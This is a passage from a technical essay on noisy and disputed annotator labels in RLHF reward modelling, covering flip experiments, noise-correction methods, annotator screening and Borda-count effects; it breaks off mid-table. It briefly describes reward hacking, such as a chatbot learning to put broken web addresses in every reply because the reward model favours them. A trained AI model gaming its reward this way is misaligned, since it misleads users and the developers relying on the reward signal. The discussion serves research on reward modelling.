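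Even a clear gain in information may improve accuracy only slightly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate from OpenAI's summaries project that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Going from $0.64N$ to $0.8N$ is about a third of a doubling, so it would add less than half a point. Of the paper's four datasets, the one that benefited most from extra data gained 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, so removing the random clickers there might add about 0.8 to 1.5 points. These figures leave out the shrunken gaps, which the removal would also repair.

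### Mistakes that more labels cannot fix

Flip rates vary from pair to pair. A tired annotator might reverse 5% of labels on short responses and 35% on long ones. If the true reward gap is 1 in both cases, the reward model will learn a gap of 0.89 for the short pair and 0.28 for the long one. It will still rank the responses in each pair correctly, but it will treat quality as if it mattered about three times as much in short responses. More labels from the same annotators would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

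On some pairs the flip rate can exceed ½. For example, one answer might be fluent but give the wrong dose of a medicine, while the other is clumsier but gives the right dose. Suppose 95% of annotators would choose the right dose if they noticed it, but most read for style and skip the number, so that 70% of the labels are reversed. Only 32% of the recorded labels will then favour the right dose. A majority vote of 25 people would be right about 3% of the time, far less often than a single label. Annotators who choose at random can't produce this result, because they are right half the time.

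A bias that annotators share acts like an extra term in the score. Suppose the 53-word answer about necklaces is half a point better, but annotators' habit of rewarding length adds a full point to the 356-word one. About 62% of annotators will choose the long answer. If a fifth of the workforce clicks at random, that share falls to 60%, and removing the random clickers raises it to 62% again. Screening them out strengthens every consistent pattern in the labels, including the ones the buyer doesn't want.

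A neural network can also learn a shortcut that few annotators consciously use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes bad reward models partly to noisy labels and partly to the network's tendency to rely on easy cues such as length, phrasing and style. If the longer answer really is better in most training pairs, length predicts the labels well, and the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer indicates quality.

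### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

To test the effect of random mistakes, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from four public datasets: HH-RLHF (the published data from Anthropic's early project), UltraFeedback, preferences from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and SafeRLHF. They then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

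With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and most kept more than 90%. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely resistant to noise and say performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped.

The share of accuracy that a reward model keeps understates the damage from wrong labels, because random guessing already gets 50% of pairs right. A model that starts at 70% and keeps 90% of its accuracy ends at 63%, which cuts its advantage over guessing by about a third. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% of its accuracy. If it started at 70%, it ended at about 55%.

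The models also became less confident as the flip rate rose. For every model size and dataset, the predicted probability that the labelled winner would win moved towards 50%. This is expected from the formula for random flips, since at a flip rate of 30% no response should win more than 70% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that flips mostly make a reward model less certain and seldom make it confidently wrong.

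They also measured calibration error, which is the average difference between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. On UltraFeedback it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of labels. This doesn't mean that the noisy reward model was better, because a useless model can also have low calibration error. For example, a model that always answers 50% has zero calibration error if the test set contains every pair in both orders.

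Confidence collapsed faster for HH-RLHF and the LMSYS data than for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise to begin with. But they also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are usually much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. This could explain at least part of the faster collapse, because careful people will split more evenly on similar responses.

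A newer experiment used labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 and replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. They then scored the reward models on two public benchmarks:

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
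|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

At 25%, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by about four points on RewardBench, although the paper's main text describes it as matching the baseline overall. Most of the drop came from reasoning questions (0.804 to 0.722) and difficult chat questions (0.728 to 0.678), while scores on safety questions barely changed.

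Replacing 25% of labels with random ones reversed only about 11% of all labels in the experiment and turned a few more into ties, because a random draw from seven levels lands on the opposite side three times in seven. In the coin-flip model, this resembles a workforce that guesses on a quarter of its pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels up or down one level at random. This hardly mattered even when they did it to the whole dataset, which gave a RewardBench score of 0.846. Because the steps were random, they don't represent annotators who consistently overrate or underrate the strength of their preferences, although the paper makes that comparison and calls the noise systematic. A single step can also turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The result is reassuring about sloppy use of a rating scale, but the experiment didn't test a workforce whose ratings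 are skewed in one direction.

The scores in the shift experiment also varied erratically. The reasoning score was 0.726 with 75% of labels moved and 0.881 with 100% moved. More corruption can't plausibly have made the labels more informative, so differences of a few points between runs, including the four-point fall on RewardBench, may be due to chance. But the decline from 25% to 100% random labels is steady enough to be convincing.

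Wrong labels lower a reward model's accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025, *Two Minds Better Than One*) flipped 20% and then 40% of labels and trained reward models with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and then 60.6% for Skywork, a curated dataset, but only from 66.5% to 65.8% and then 64.4% for HH-RLHF. The smaller drop doesn't show that HH-RLHF is more resistant to wrong labels, because a reward model that starts at 66.5% has much less accuracy to lose.

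### Why the chatbot can get worse while accuracy holds up

The reward model's accuracy depends only on which response in a pair gets the higher score, but the reinforcement learning step also depends on the gap between the scores. If the developer penalises drift from the starting model with strength $\beta$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$.

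Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the sympathetic and the blunt reply, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With the true reward gap of 1, the trained model would choose the sympathetic reply 88% of the time. With 20% of the labels flipped, the learned gap is 0.57 and the trained model would choose it only 76% of the time, even though the reward model still correctly scores the sympathetic reply higher.

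The developer could restore the 88% by lowering $\beta$ to about 0.28, but this doesn't repair the large gaps, which have shrunk by more. If two replies start out equally likely and one is six points worse, a model trained without flips would write the worse one about once in 160,000 times. With flips and the lower $\beta$, that rises to about once in 130. Real reward models won't follow the formula this closely, for the reason given earlier, but the example shows why a developer who cares most about rare, serious failures should worry about shrunken gaps.

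Training also favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and that both scores and true quality follow bell curves. If their correlation is 0.8, the reward model ranks 79.5% of random pairs correctly, and if noise lowers the correlation to 0.6, it ranks 70.5% correctly. The reward model keeps 89% of its accuracy, but the selected responses lose a quarter of their advantage over an average response.

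Wrong labels are more dangerous when they are concentrated on one kind of response than when they are scattered. The crowdworkers who labelled data for Bai and colleagues often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. If 1% of test pairs contain such an address and the reward model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by only one percentage point. But a language model trained with that reward model can learn to put a web address in every reply.

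Accuracy also counts a narrow mistake and a confident one equally. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a standard reward model with one trained on all seven levels of the labels. On RewardBench, the standard model made 433 mistakes, in which the wrong response led by 3.8 points on average. The other made 282, with an average lead of 0.5. They take this as a sign that the second model's rewards are safer for reinforcement learning. Some of the difference in leads may come from the scale of the scores, which depends on the training method, so a lead of 0.5 in one model could mean as much as a larger lead in the other.

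*Two Minds Better Than One* provides some direct evidence from trained chatbots. The researchers tracked how well a reward model fitted each pair during training and divided the pairs into three groups: "robust" pairs, which it fitted easily; "non-robust" pairs, which it kept getting wrong; and "ambiguous" pairs, on which its fit fluctuated. They then trained a reward model on each group, using half as many pairs as in the full dataset, and used each reward model to train a chatbot. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' replies with reference answers.

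| Reward model's training data | Wins on helpfulness | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Non-robust pairs | 20.3% | 30.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 25.3% | 47.4% |

Half of the data produced a better chatbot than all of it, but the other half wasn't necessarily mislabelled. When the researchers read the ambiguous pairs, they found many whose responses people would struggle to tell apart, and a reward model trained only on close calls will do badly however careful the annotators were. The result may be better evidence about which pairs are worth paying people to label than about which annotators are worth keeping.

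When the same researchers flipped labels on purpose, the harm was smaller. They trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. With 20% of labels flipped, the win rate (counting a tie as half a win) fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpful requests and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmful ones. The worked examples might suggest a larger effect. The experiment doesn't show how a reward model trained on such labels would behave under longer reinforcement learning, where the chatbot has more opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes.

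### Is 39% of HH-RLHF mislabelled?

The effect of noise depends on how much of it real datasets contain, and the published estimates are shaky. Most strikingly, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in HH-RLHF at 38.97%, based on flagging 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

Pan and colleagues looked for wrong labels with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags an item when its recorded label conflicts strongly enough with a model's prediction. A flagged label is therefore not necessarily wrong. They describe flagged samples as ones that "potentially contain noisy preferences", but they use the flagged share as the estimated noise rate.

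The way they counted samples also seems to be a problem. HH-RLHF has about half as many comparisons as their 321,600 samples, and their method scores one response at a time, so they probably split each comparison into a chosen response labelled good and a rejected one labelled bad. If so, when both answers to a question were excellent, one would still be labelled bad. If a model rated both as excellent, its rating would contradict the bad label, and Cleanlab might flag that label even though the annotator had made no mistake.

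The paper's other estimates fit this explanation:

| Dataset | Estimated noise |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% |
| SHP | 47.8% |

The three datasets with low estimates contain a separate rating for each response, so a good response can get a good label however good the other one is. HH-RLHF and SHP, which consists of answers from Reddit, record only which of two responses people preferred. A model that couldn't predict the labels at all would also give an estimate close to 50%, so the figure for SHP may mostly reflect how hard it is to tell from a single comment whether people preferred it to another.

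The estimate counts disagreement as error. Pan and colleagues assume that every response has one true value, and they list subjective standards and disagreement over ambiguous prompts among the sources of noise. Under that assumption, a careful person with a minority view produces wrong labels. Their main experiments don't test the 39% figure, because they use the three datasets with low estimates and deliberately flip more labels.

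An earlier estimate for HH-RLHF is lower. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the dataset in different random orders, then averaged the models' score gaps between the two responses in each pair. For about 25% of pairs, the average favoured the response the annotator had rejected, even though the models had been trained on the annotator's label.

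They then had GPT-4 label the validation set and sorted its pairs by average gap. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 95.6% of the time in the 500 pairs where the ten models most strongly supported it, 54.4% of the time near a gap of zero, and 16.4% of the time in the 500 pairs where the models most strongly opposed it. The last group therefore probably contains many wrong labels. This isn't proof, because the reward models and GPT-4 could share a preference that a careful annotator wouldn't have, such as for longer answers.

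In one of the pairs in the middle, by contrast, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine. One response was "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other was "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average gap was 0.0027, and it's hard to see how either choice could be an error.

Annotators who made no mistakes could also produce a figure of 25%. The project's 63% agreement rate is compatible with careful annotators labeling pairs that split people 75 to 25. A quarter of the labels would then go against the majority, and a good reward model would side with the majority each time.

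Later papers tend to present such figures as more certain when they repeat them. *Two Minds Better Than One* says that 20 to 40% of pairs in open datasets may be corrupted, citing Shen and colleagues among others. The percentages of about that size in Shen and colleagues' paper are mostly agreement rates subtracted from 100 or shares of labels that the researchers flipped themselves.

### Correcting for noise during training

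A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can change the training method instead of the workforce. A common choice is label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues used on HH-RLHF. Standard training treats the annotator's choice as certain. With smoothing, the penalty for each pair becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log P - \alpha\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice and $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. Ordinary training can always reduce the penalty on a pair by widening the gap. With smoothing, the penalty starts to rise again once $P$ passes $1-\alpha$, so the reward model has less reason to memorise an odd label.

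On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping a further share $\alpha$ of the labels, but without the randomness, so it doesn't undo the flips already there. If the flip rate is 20% and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the flips multiply the recorded preference's distance from ½ by 0.6, and smoothing multiplies it by another 0.8. Smoothing makes the reward model's predictions less extreme, which can help with a small dataset, but it further shrinks the gaps that the flips have already shrunk.

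A developer can restore the gaps by building the flip rate into the formula. If 64% of labels favour the sympathetic reply and the flip rate is 20%, the true share is about 73%, and the training penalty can account for this. The correction recovers the size of the gap but not the lost information, so the developer still needs 2.8 times as many labels. The correction also depends on knowing the flip rate. If the true rate were 10% and the developer assumed 20%, a gap of 1 would become about 1.4.

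Wang and colleagues went further and reversed suspicious labels. They sorted the training pairs by average gap and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. When they reversed the labels in those tenths and trained again, accuracy improved.

The improvement was almost guaranteed, because reversing every label in a training set roughly reverses the reward model's preferences. A model that got 40% of pairs right should then get about 60%. The experiment confirms that the original labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, but the researchers had picked them for that reason. It can't show whether the annotators were careless or had unusual tastes. If the labels were honest minority views, reversing them would do the same harm as TriTrust's negative trust values.

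Newer methods leave suspicious labels out of training. *Two Minds Better Than One* proposes collaborative reward modelling (CRM), which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its predictions, and the other model trains on them. A single model trained on its own selection would keep the labels that fit its existing mistakes. Exchanging selections reduces this problem because the two models will make somewhat different mistakes. CRM also moves from pairs with wide gaps between the responses to pairs with narrow ones, to keep the two models at a similar level.

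The researchers compared CRM with standard training and three other methods designed for noisy labels. These are their average accuracies over five combinations of training and test data:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| cDPO (smoothed labels) | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| rDPO (built-in flip rate) | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
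| ROPO | 73.2% | 69.7% | 57.7% |
| CRM | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

CRM did best at every noise level. With 20% of labels flipped, it beat standard training on the original data. The three older methods helped a little at 20% and did worse than standard training at 40%.

CRM's advantage may not come mainly from catching wrong labels. For reward models trained on HH-RLHF and tested on RewardBench, it gained 11.1 points with no added flips and 9.9 points with 40%. If it worked mainly by removing flipped labels, it would probably help more when there were more to remove. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF already contains unreliable labels. CRM also discards a fifth of each batch even without added flips, and the discarded pairs are probably the closest and strangest ones, whether or not their labels are wrong. The ordering from easy to hard accounts for 2.1 to 2.6 points on RewardBench.

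Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. One collection consists of the labelled responses, and the other of the reward model's current predictions for them. Matching labelled response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ costs

$$\|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where the first part measures how much the two texts differ in meaning, and the second how badly the recorded label $r_i$ fits the prediction $\hat r_j$. A label is expensive to match if similar responses have very different predicted values. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches only a set share of the data at each step and doesn't train on the rest. They set that share to one minus the noise rate estimated by Cleanlab.

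The main test used three datasets with 20% of the training labels flipped and the test labels unchanged. Compared with standard training, SelectiveRM, which corrects for label noise, lowered the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best rival method, ILDE, reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so most of the gain came from correcting for noise rather than from SelectiveRM's particular way of doing it.

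The chatbots trained with the reward models improved less than the reward models did. Pan and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF to train reward models and then chatbots, and had another language model judge whether the chatbots' replies to harmful requests were safe. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, SelectiveRM raised the safety score of a Qwen chatbot from 0.727 to 0.745 and that of a Llama chatbot from 0.953 to 0.965. The largest gain on any of their three tests was about five points. Each chatbot had only 20 steps of reinforcement learning, which may have been too few to reveal a bad reward model's faults.

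SelectiveRM relies on the assumption that similar responses deserve similar labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if wrong labels form a consistent pattern, as they do when many annotators share a bias. On contested requests, SelectiveRM may also discard careful minority labels because they conflict with the labels on similar responses. With the estimate from Cleanlab, it would leave out 39% of the HH-RLHF data.

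Duan and colleagues try to correct for biases as well as random noise. Their reward model describes each response by a small number of factors that can only be zero or positive, then combines them using a single set of weights. Training pushes many of these weights towards zero, which is meant to remove accidental cues while keeping real reasons for preferring a response. That seems plausible for a cue that predicts labels only occasionally. But if annotators consistently reward length, length will be one of the factors that best predict the labels, and nothing in the labels shows that it shouldn't count.

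### Why these methods don't replace screening

Unlike the reliability scores of Huang and colleagues or the trust values in TriTrust, these training methods don't take into account who gave each label. Their formulas contain a prompt, one or two responses and the label. The experiments compare them with other training methods, but not with removing annotators. The researchers could hardly have tested removal, because they flipped labels across the whole dataset and so created no careless individuals to remove.

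Discarding surprising labels loses useful information. Suppose 100 annotators each label one pair that splits careful people 73 to 27, and 20 of them click at random. About 22 of the 80 careful annotators will choose the less popular response, as will about 10 of the random clickers. A method that discards surprising labels would target all 32, although about two thirds of them come from careful annotators. With a 95-to-5 split, only four careful annotators would choose the less popular response, so most of the surprising labels would come from random clickers.

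A buyer who knew which 20 people were clicking at random could remove them and keep every minority label from a careful worker. Identifying people therefore makes more difference on contested pairs than on clear ones, where filtering individual labels works best. Checks on clear pairs can identify the random clickers, since someone who clicks at random there will probably do the same elsewhere.

A fair comparison of screening with CRM or SelectiveRM would need a dataset that records who gave each label and includes some annotators who clicked at random. Only the researchers would know which annotators those were. One team could screen the annotators, another could use CRM or SelectiveRM, and a third could do both. The researchers could then train a chatbot on each version and see whether screening was worth its cost.

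## How disagreement, and removing dissenters, changes the reward model

When a buyer removes a careful annotator by mistake, it usually just loses some good labels. The mistake does more harm if the removed annotators share an opinion, because the reward model then learns from a different population.

### Two groups and three replies

In an earlier example, a user wanted help with a video game about overthrowing the US government. Suppose the chatbot can write three replies. Reply A helps fully, reply B helps but leaves out anything that resembles a real plan, and reply C refuses. Of 100 careful annotators, 60 rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40 are more cautious and rank them B, C, A.

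If annotators compare every pair equally often, the labels come out like this:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% choose A |
| A against C | 60% choose A |
| B against C | 100% choose B |

A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these labels put B 0.31 points above A and C 1.24 points below A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 40% do. Most annotators prefer A to either alternative, but B scores higher because it beats C every time, so the next stage of training will push the chatbot towards B.

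Now suppose the buyer screens annotators against the majority's answers, which are A over B, A over C, and B over C. The 60 match all three, while the cautious 40 match only the last, so their agreement rate is 33%, below the 50% expected from random clicking. The buyer removes them, every remaining annotator ranks A first, and the chatbot learns to help in full.

A overtakes B once cautious annotators make up less than a third of those who remain, so the buyer doesn't have to remove all of them. If 40 of 100 annotators are cautious, removing 11 of those 40 is enough. Meta removed a similar share of Community Alignment's workforce, though for failing checks and not for their preferences. A filter that removed the same proportion of both groups would leave B in first place.

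A company could reasonably choose either result. A has majority support, but 40% of annotators rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. In this example, though, a rule meant to catch careless work determines the result, and the company may never realise it had a choice. It could have avoided this by testing annotators only on B against C, where both groups choose B and someone clicking at random fails half the time.

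The choice of pairs also affects which response ranks first. If annotators compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A comes first without any screening. If the chatbot never produces a refusal (C), A beats B by 60 to 40. So including C can decide whether A or B wins, even though C is nobody's favourite.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain the general rule behind this example. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, a passing mood, or the instructions the annotator was following. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count.

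Under the Borda count, an old voting rule, each voter choosing among three candidates gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. In the example, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. The Borda count always ranks candidates in the same order as their average win rates, because each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it.

The link to training comes from the condition that the best-fitting scores have to meet. For every response $a$, the number of wins that the model predicts must equal the number in the labels:

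$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$. The right-hand side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left-hand side rises with the score $r_a$, so a response with more recorded wins must have a higher score. For reply B, the predicted wins are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C. They add up to 1.4, the same total as the recorded shares of 0.4 and 1, although neither prediction matches the recorded share for that pair.

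The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. Real preference data rarely meets these conditions. Many prompts have only two responses, and between two responses the Borda count favours the more popular one. But a neural network tends to give similar scores to similar responses, so labels comparing full help, cautious help and refusals across thousands of prompts can combine much as A, B and C do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work that connects machine learning with voting theory, cites Dai and Fleisig for the related caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write an enormous range of responses and may change while the developer is still collecting labels.

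The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If more than 20 of the 60 who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall below A's and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from known results about voting, not from observing annotators, and most annotators probably know too little about the training to exploit it.

A comparison also records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions and asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose they are 80% of customers and each loses one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains 20. The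 information then brings an average benefit of 3.2 points, but 80% of the labels count against it.

More labels wouldn't help, because the researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. They warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and don't conclude that those with the strongest feelings should get their way. They find hidden context harmless when it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the Borda count then normally gives the same order as the average benefit. This covers a tired annotator who misjudges every response by a random amount, but not two groups with opposing views.

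### How much disagreement is sincere

The example assumes that all 100 annotators are careful. Whether real disagreement is mostly like this is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues, who put most disagreement down to individual taste, counted the apparent causes in samples of divided pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These were some of the causes, and one pair could have several:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
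|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

When annotators disagree over an error, some of them may simply have missed it. The other causes in this list are plausible reasons for careful people to disagree, but the researchers inferred them from the responses without asking the annotators.

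For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Most sets of responses contrasted either secular with traditional values, or self-expression with a concern for economic and physical security. Choices varied widely within every country, with a substantial share of people favoring each side of both contrasts.

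Some of that spread must be due to chance, however. Each participant saw only about seven prompts for each pair of values, and the main analysis excluded any where they chose the chatbot's default response. Someone who clicked at random would typically score about 0.18 away from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale on each pair. The survey is good evidence that views differ within countries, but the scores probably exaggerate how far apart individuals are.

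Safety ratings also differ between groups. In DICES-350, a public dataset, more than 100 crowdworkers rated the same 350 conversations with a Google chatbot. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, cite an analysis by Prabhakaran and colleagues which found that white men were more likely to rate a conversation safe, while Latinx and multiracial raters rated more of them unsafe. Random clicking wouldn't produce this pattern if it were equally common in every group, but carelessness could if one group had more people who clicked "safe" every time.

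A study of hate speech largely avoids that problem by comparing annotators with themselves. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used ratings of 50,000 social media comments by 10,000 people. Their model separates how hateful a comment is from how severe the annotator is:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

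where $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta$ the difficulty of the survey question, $\alpha$ the annotator's reluctance to give high ratings, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching level $k$ on the scale. A person who rates everything as more hateful than others do gets a low $\alpha$, and the model doesn't treat their ratings as mistakes.

The researchers then estimated $\alpha$ separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving the next higher rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black, after allowing for how hateful the comments were. For the median white annotator, the figure was 0.97. Carelessness seems unlikely to produce this difference, since careless annotators would have to err in different directions depending on the target.

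These results concern ratings of single texts and don't fully carry over to preference labels. A rater's general severity cancels out when they compare two responses, because it affects both. Only a leaning that depends on the content, such as the one Sachdeva and colleagues measured, will change which response wins.

Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each DICES annotator's ratings correlated with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all annotators and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within the ten groups defined by race and gender, so some groups varied more than the whole workforce on this measure. A buyer who recruited a few people from every group could still miss many views.

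### Whom the filters remove

The two-group example predicts that filters based on agreement will remove sincere dissenters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this on real data in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets in which many people had answered the same questions and the original researchers had kept the answers of people they classed as spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified: DICES-350, with 19 spammers among 123 annotators, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their jobs, with 40 among 207.

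They ranked annotators in three ways and removed the lowest scorers. The first ranking used each annotator's average kappa with the others. The second used CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. The third used MACE, a model in which an annotator either gives the one correct answer or follows a personal spamming pattern, such as always answering "no".

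On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the methods classified annotators more accurately at any cutoff than removing nobody would have. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator takes one away, so at every cutoff, at least half of the people removed were genuine. On DICES, kappa and MACE were more accurate than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best at 2 to 4%, which is no more than five people in a dataset with 19 spammers.

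When more than about 5% of annotators were removed, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the variety of answers generally shrank, fastest with CrowdTruth. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators if a buyer uses these methods on subjective questions.

The methods failed partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behaviour. They worked well on simulated spammers who answered at random, but most real spammers answered much like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. A worker who always gives the most common answer will agree with others fairly often, and can outscore a careful worker with unusual views.

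In preference labeling, if the software shuffles the responses, an annotator who always clicks on the left produces labels that look random, which agreement methods handle better than a repeated answer. But someone who always picks the longer response is still, in effect, repeating one answer. The study is also limited because both datasets consist of ratings or survey answers, and the original researchers may have misjudged who was a spammer. Still, it is direct evidence that common filters remove people because of their views.

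Filters can also treat groups unequally for reasons unrelated to their views. Community Alignment's annotators had to explain their choices in English, and many of those over 55 struggled with the labelling software. A rule that counts failures can turn a small disadvantage on each item into a large one. Suppose auditors rate as poor 2% of explanations from careful annotators who write English fluently, and 6% from careful annotators who don't. If each annotator writes 19 explanations and the buyer removes anyone with two or more poor ones, about 5% of the fluent writers and 32% of the others would be removed, even if both groups judge responses equally well.

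Unequal pass rates don't prove that a test is unfair, though. Suppose 91% of one group passes and 80% of another does. The test could be treating equally careful people equally, passing 95% of careful people and 20% of careless ones in both groups, if 95% of the first group were careful but only 80% of the second. The same pass rates could also arise if 95% of both groups were careful but the test passed only 83% of careful people in the second group, perhaps because of the test's language.

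To tell these cases apart, the buyer needs a measure of care that doesn't share the test's possible flaw, such as how consistently people in each group label repeated pairs in their own language. If equally consistent people pass the test at different rates depending on their group, the test is probably measuring something other than care. Equal pass rates don't prove the test is fair, because it could be too hard on a group that is more careful than average.

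### Ways to keep disagreement in the data

Some views are lost before labeling begins because annotators can't choose a reply that the model never produces. For example, a religious user who writes about struggling with a loss might want a reply that draws on their faith. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that when researchers drew four responses independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response reflecting traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four responses that represented diverse values.

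Making the sets of responses more varied takes almost no extra resources, and it made a large difference in training experiments where a language model chose the responses that matched a given set of values. Fine-tuning barely moved chatbots towards those values when the researchers had drawn the responses independently. With the more varied sets, the trained chatbots beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

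A buyer can keep every annotator's label instead of storing only the majority's choice. The main cost is paying several people to judge the same pair. For the same money, a buyer can get ten opinions on each pair or cover ten times as many pairs with one opinion each. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, while HH-RLHF has one annotator per prompt.

Keeping every annotator's label isn't enough for an ordinary reward model to recognize disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on all the MultiPref labels instead of majority votes, it became less confident on pairs where annotators agreed, and its average probability fell from 79% to 67%. But it still couldn't tell those pairs from divided ones. Given one pair of each kind, it had the smaller score gap on the divided pair only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

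A single score has no way to represent division. If two responses have nearly equal scores, annotators may think both are equally good, or half of them may love one and hate the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, every response has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

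where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of annotators should choose response 1. If both spreads are 2, only 64% should.

One pair can't show which explanation is right, because a smaller gap with less spread would also give 64%. The model has to estimate the spread from many comparisons, or from extra information such as how strong each preference was. Zhang and colleagues used both that information and several labels per pair. On MultiPref, their version detected disagreement better than the version that used only the choices, but was still far from reliable. It identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 54.9%. It was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model at predicting which response an annotator would choose.

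The developer also has to decide what to do with the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that judges each response by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested whether the models preferred harmful replies to safe ones on prompts designed to trick a chatbot:

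| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
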